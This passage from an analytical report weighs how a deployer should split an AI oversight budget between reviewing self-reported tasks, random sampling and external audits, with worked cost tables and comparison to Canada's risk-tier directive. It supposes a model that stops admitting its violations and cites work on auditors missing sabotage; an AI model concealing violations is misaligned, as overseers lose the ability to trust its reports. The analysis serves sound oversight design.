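Suppose catching a violation in the invented deployment saves $200 on average. A $10 review of a task the model reported has a 38% chance of finding a violation, so each dollar prevents about $7.55 of harm. For a task with no report, the chance is 0.4% and each dollar prevents about 8 cents of harm. The deployer should therefore review all 1,590 reported tasks first.

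In practice the returns seldom become exactly equal. Here the return on review falls from $7.55 to 8 cents in a single step, and audits can only be bought whole. The deployer can buy the option with the best return first, then the next best, until the money runs out. But when some purchases are large and indivisible, it should also compare complete ways of splitting the budget.

A review prevents less harm if the reviewer can't correct the mistake. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank an AI system's answers for review by multiplying the chance that each is wrong by how easily a reviewer could fix it and how much harm it would do, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough money to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and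 the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of them. The full ranking selected 144 wrong answers, and the evidence was enough to correct about 102.

The full ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. It selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because the evidence seldom showed how to correct them. The researchers set the scores for fixability and harm themselves, so a deployer would need its own scores. A bank might also want to stop a bad answer that it can't correct, but this test didn't count that as a benefit.

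*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranks cases by how much a person's input should improve the final decision. Across 25 combinations of readers and tasks, this ranking did better on average than two existing methods of choosing which cases to hand to people, whether the budget covered 5% of cases or 50%.

### Why an audit is hard to price

The return on a deep audit depends on the chance that a serious fault exists, the chance that the audit finds it, and the harm that finding it would prevent. Only for the chance of finding it is there much evidence, and *AuditBench* suggests it is roughly 31% to 58% for the best tool.

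If the bank puts the chance of a serious fault at 10%, an audit has a 3% to 6% chance of finding one. But the bank has little basis for the 10%. If it used an estimate of 1% or 30% instead, the audit's chance of finding a fault could be anywhere from 0.3% to 17%. The bank can predict the result of reviewing a reported task much better, because last month's reviews show how often those reports are right.

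Spending more on an audit may not make it much more likely to succeed. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found only a weak link between how much auditors spent on experiments and whether they succeeded. However, the auditors chose how much to spend, so the result doesn't establish how a larger budget would have affected their success.

Real audits can also cost far more than the invented $40,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that the most basic outside audit of a leading AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. One lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access could cost several million a year. These audits would examine a developer's safety and security practices, a much bigger job than examining one bank's agents.

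### Four plans for $50,000

The deployer could spend its whole monthly budget on random reviews (plan A), or read every reported task and a random sample of the others (plan B). It could buy an audit and spend what remains on reported tasks (plan C). Or it could buy one audit a quarter and spread the cost over three months (plan D).

| Plan | Audit | Reviews in the month | Violations caught | 95% margin of error for the violation rate |
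|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | None | 5,000 random | 50 | ±0.28 points |
| B | None | 1,590 reported, 3,410 random unreported | 614 | ±0.21 points |
| C | One this month | 1,000 reported | 377 | No estimate |
| D | One a quarter | 1,590 reported, 2,076 random unreported | 608 | ±0.27 points |

The catches come from the number of reviews in each group and the share of that group with a violation:

A: 5,000 × 1% = 50

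B: 600 + 3,410 × (400 ÷ 98,410) ≈ 614

C: 1,000 × (600 ÷ 1,590) ≈ 377

D: 600 + 2,076 × (400 ÷ 98,410) ≈ 608

Plan D has 3,666 reviews because a third of $40,000 is $13,333, which leaves $36,667 a month.

In plans B and D, reviewers read every reported task, so only the unreported tasks add uncertainty to the estimated rate. These make up 98.4% of the total, and 0.41% of them contain a violation:

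A: 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.28 points

B: 0.984 × 1.96 × √(0.0041 × 0.9959 ÷ 3,410) ≈ 0.21 points

D: 0.984 × 1.96 × √(0.0041 × 0.9959 ÷ 2,076) ≈ 0.27 points

Plan B beats plan A on both counts. Neyman allocation would narrow plan B's margin of error only slightly and would catch far fewer violations. Plan C gives no estimate of the overall rate, because nobody reads the tasks that the model didn't report.

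Spreading the cost of an audit over a quarter catches more violations than paying for it in a single month. Plan D, which spreads the cost, would catch about 1,825 violations a quarter. A deployer that followed plan C for one month and plan B for the next two would also buy one audit a quarter, but would catch about 1,605. Plan C leaves 590 reported tasks unread in the month of the audit, while plan D gives up only reviews of unreported tasks, which seldom find anything. A deployer whose accounting rules forbid carrying money from month to month would therefore catch about 220 fewer violations a quarter.

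Tax authorities face a similar choice between catching underpayment and measuring it. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested ways of selecting returns on data from US tax audits from 2006 to 2014, using each method to pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Random selection found $12.7 million in underreported tax. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found $43.6 million, but the resulting estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%.

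A mixed method favoured risky returns but kept the selection partly random, so that the researchers could correct for that preference. It found $41.5 million, and its estimates were off by only 0.4% on average. Giving up about 5% of the money removed nearly all of the bias. However, the estimates varied more than those from random selection, with a standard deviation of 31% of the true figure rather than 15%.

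Plan B avoids this drawback because the invented model's reports put 60% of the violations into a group small enough to read in full. A deployer with vaguer warnings would probably lose some precision in order to catch more violations, as happened with the tax method.

### When the audit is worth more than the reviews

Plan C catches 237 fewer violations than plan B. If the audit has a 5% chance of finding a systemic fault, the harm from that fault has to make up for the lost catches:

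Value of the lost catches = 237 × $200 = $47,400

Break-even harm = $47,400 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $950,000

Plan C is therefore better only if finding the fault would prevent more than about $950,000 of harm, not counting the lost measurement. If reviewers recognise only 70% of violations, the lost catches are worth less and this threshold falls to about $660,000.

The quarterly audit in plan D is much easier to justify. It replaces 4,000 reviews of unreported tasks over three months, which would have caught about 16 violations worth $3,250 in total. At the same 5% chance of success, the audit is worthwhile if the fault would cost more than about $65,000. A bank whose agents might be rejecting loan applicants unfairly could plausibly face a bill that large, so plan D looks better than plan B for such a bank.

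The $65,000 threshold is so low because the money has no better use within the oversight budget. If the bank could spend the $40,000 outside that budget, the fault would have to cost $800,000 before the audit paid for itself. The random reviews in plan B do poorly on the same test. They cost $34,100 a month and prevent about $2,800 of harm, so the deployer is in effect paying $31,300 a month for measurement.

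With a $300,000 audit once a year, the deployer would have 2,500 reviews a month. It could still read every reported task, but the margin of error would widen to 0.41 points. The fault would have to cost about $490,000 for the audit to make up for the lost catches, or $6 million if the deployer could spend the money elsewhere.

### If the model stops admitting violations

All the plans except A depend heavily on the model's honesty. Suppose an update reduces the share of violations the model reports from 60% to 10%, while the number of violations and the false-positive rate stay the same. The model now reports 100 real violations and wrongly flags 990 clean tasks. The other 900 violations are among the 98,910 tasks with no report.

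| Plan | Caught when the model admits 60% | Caught when it admits 10% | What reviewers could notice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | The model admitted 5 of the 50 violations instead of 30 |
| B | 614 | 131 | 31 violations among the unreported tasks instead of 14 |
| C | 377 | 92 | 9% of the model's reports are right instead of 38% |
| D | 608 | 119 | 19 violations among the unreported tasks instead of 8 |

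In the table, the number of unreported tasks that people read in plans B and D stays the same. Because the model makes 500 fewer reports, both plans would have $5,000 left over.

In plan B, the warning sign is that violations rise from 14 to 31 while the number of random reviews stays at 3,410. Because these counts vary by chance, the deployer needs a threshold for investigating. If it investigates whenever reviewers find 22 or more violations, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months and notice the failure within a month 96% of the time. Plan D has a smaller sample, so a threshold of 15 gives about the same rate of false alarms. The deployer would then notice the failure within a month about 85% of the time, and almost certainly within two months.

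Plan C gives a misleading signal. Its reviewers confirm far fewer violations, which could mean that the model is hiding them or committing fewer. If violations had fallen from 1,000 to 167 and the model still admitted 60%, the reports would look almost the same, so a manager could easily mistake widespread concealment for better behavior.

This is the best argument for paying $31,300 a month for measurement. In plan B, the drop in honesty leads to 483 fewer catches a month, a loss of about $97,000. Random reviews would be worth their cost even if the chance of such a failure were only about 3% a month, assuming the deployer would otherwise take a year to notice it and could fix it immediately after noticing. Plan D's smaller sample provides most of that protection, though, so the argument supports keeping a random sample, but not necessarily one of 3,410 tasks.

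Good results after human correction can also hide a worsening agent. Azevedo (2026) calls this "masking" in *Minimal Oversight*. In his example, an agent gets 66.7% of its work right and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. If the agent's success rate fell to 50%, 85% of the finished work would still be right. Azevedo therefore recommends using the quality of an agent's work before correction to decide how much freedom to give it. The invented deployer should track the 1% of tasks that break a rule, even if reviewers repair most of the damage.

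### Stakes, volume, access and updates

Greater harm from each violation favours reviews over audits. If a catch saves $10,000 instead of $200, the 16 violations that plan D gives up in a quarter are worth about $163,000, and the audit has to find a fault costing about $3.3 million. Greater possible harm from a systemic fault favours audits. The bank therefore needs to estimate the harm from a single bad payment separately from the harm from a flaw that affects every loan decision.

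Small changes in the stakes can call for a very different amount of review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models people approving an agent's actions in advance, when errors can spread through later actions that nobody reviews. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is:

Unreviewed share = (review cost − harm per action) ÷ (2 × rate of spread × harm per action)

If a review costs $10 and the rate of spread is 1.5, the work's illustrative value, the formula gives no routine review at $2 of expected harm per action, review of 22% of actions at $3, and review of 67% at $5. The invented deployment has $2 of expected harm per task, because 1% of tasks contain a violation that costs $200. If each violation cost $500, the expected harm would be $5, so a plan that was sensible for $200 violations may be badly wrong. Nobody has measured the rate of spread for such agents, so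 a deployer can't use this model to set the exact share of actions to review.

Higher volume favours audits. With a million tasks a month and the same 50 cents a task, the budget would be $500,000. Reading all the reported tasks would cost $159,000, and the same 3,410 random reviews would still measure the rate to within about 0.21 points. A monthly audit would bring the total to $233,100, less than half the budget. The deployer could use the rest to run an automated monitor on every transcript.

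A deployer with 10,000 tasks would have only $5,000 a month. After reading the reported tasks, it could afford 341 random reviews, which would find one or two violations. An audit would cost eight months' budget, so the deployer would do better to share one with other customers or to choose a developer that lets outsiders audit its models.

Access to the model's internals is worth paying for only if it makes the audit more likely to succeed. At a 5% chance of success, plan D's audit needs a $65,000 fault to break even, and at 10% it needs about $33,000. Since black-box tools did best in *AuditBench*, a customer without access shouldn't assume its chance is hopelessly low. It can also ask for access in its contract. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, tells federal departments to keep the right to test the proprietary systems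 they license and to let outside experts review them. A government can insist on such terms more easily than a mid-sized bank.

Frequent updates shorten the time an audit's findings hold, which favours reviews over audits. If the audited model stays in use for three months, plan D's audit breaks even when it finds a fault costing about $22,000 a month. If the developer replaces the model after one month, the fault has to cost $65,000 a month. Random reviews also have to start again after an update, but the deployer can buy them in small numbers as needed.

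A deployer can also adjust the split as results come in. Ye and Lyu tested a method that learns during the work which tasks most need human labels. It matched the accuracy of spreading labels evenly with up to 22.7% fewer labels on artificial data, but at most 4.5% fewer on a real survey. A saving of 4.5% on 5,000 reviews would be $2,250 a month, which might not cover the cost of running a more complicated system.

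### Setting oversight by risk tier

Many rules sort systems into tiers and fix the checks for each tier, which makes these calculations unnecessary. Canada's directive covers systems that make or support federal decisions about people and businesses. Departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways of reducing it in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and the score puts the system at one of four levels.

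| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Outside experts who must review the system | Who approves its operation |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | The system may | At least one | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A person | At least one | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | At least two | The Treasury Board |

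At Levels II, III and IV, departments can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

Under this rule, a system that scores 50% can decide by itself, while one that scores 51% needs a person to make every final decision. If the bank applied the rule to 5,000 loan decisions a month, that one-point difference would raise its spending on these reviews from nothing to its entire $50,000. The marginal rule would never produce such a large jump in spending from such a small change in risk.

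A more serious objection is that tiers don't depend on what checks find. Two lending systems could both be at Level III even if one broke a rule in 1% of decisions and the other in 0.01%. A Level II system could break a rule in 10% of its decisions, and a person still wouldn't have to make any of them. The measures a level requires don't change the level either, because a department has to complete a new assessment to do that.

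The questionnaire's instructions also require departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about its system could therefore face fewer requirements than one that has investigated the risks. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, warns more generally that errors and misreadings can make such scores a source of risk.

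*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that no one can list an AI system's risks in advance, because risk comes from the system's interaction with people and incentives, and changes as they do. The bank's agents might check identities harmlessly at first and become dangerous once clients learn how to mislead them. The same objection applies to any fixed plan, including a budget split based on last year's violation rate.

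Canada's directive makes some use of experience by requiring departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule and update their assessments when a system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board suggests more frequent updates for systems with high volumes or high impact levels. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would also have departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems. Even with these changes, a bad result would not automatically move a system to a higher impact level.

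Triggers could fill that gap. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) combines risk tiers with "if-then" rules, so that certain patterns of incidents automatically lead to stricter access, independent review or suspension. Plan B's threshold of 22 violations could be such a trigger. If reviewers found that many, the bank could stop using the self-reports to choose tasks for review until it understood what had changed.

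Another approach is to apply tiers to failures instead of whole systems. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), people must handle every failure in the two most severe categories. They sample the marginal failures, and software handles the least serious ones. This matches oversight more closely to what the checks find, but it doesn't help with failures the checks miss.

Tiers also don't settle what to do when the required work exceeds the budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer and risk tier. When cases exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Without such a limit, a department could obey a rule requiring a human decision by having tired staff approve whatever the system recommends.

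Fixed audit schedules can be just as unrealistic. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) proposes external audits every quarter for systems with risks such as safety failures or discrimination, every six months for privacy and security risks, and every year for moderate risks. The quarterly schedule matches plan D and would take $160,000 of the invented deployer's $600,000 annual budget. At $300,000 an audit, it would cost $1.2 million, twice the budget.

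Tiers still have advantages. A deployer can apply them before it has data on violations, and an outsider can check whether it followed them. Tiers can also protect a person's claim to a human decision, which the marginal rule leaves out. For example, someone refused a government benefit may be owed a human decision even if the human would seldom decide differently.

The bank could therefore use a tier rule to set minimum checks and the marginal rule to divide the remaining money. The minimum should include a random sample of unreported tasks, because managers who need to save money will be tempted to cut it first. In plan D, cutting all 2,076 of those reviews would save $20,760 a month, and the bank would catch only about eight fewer violations. But it would then have no good way to tell if the model stopped reporting the others.
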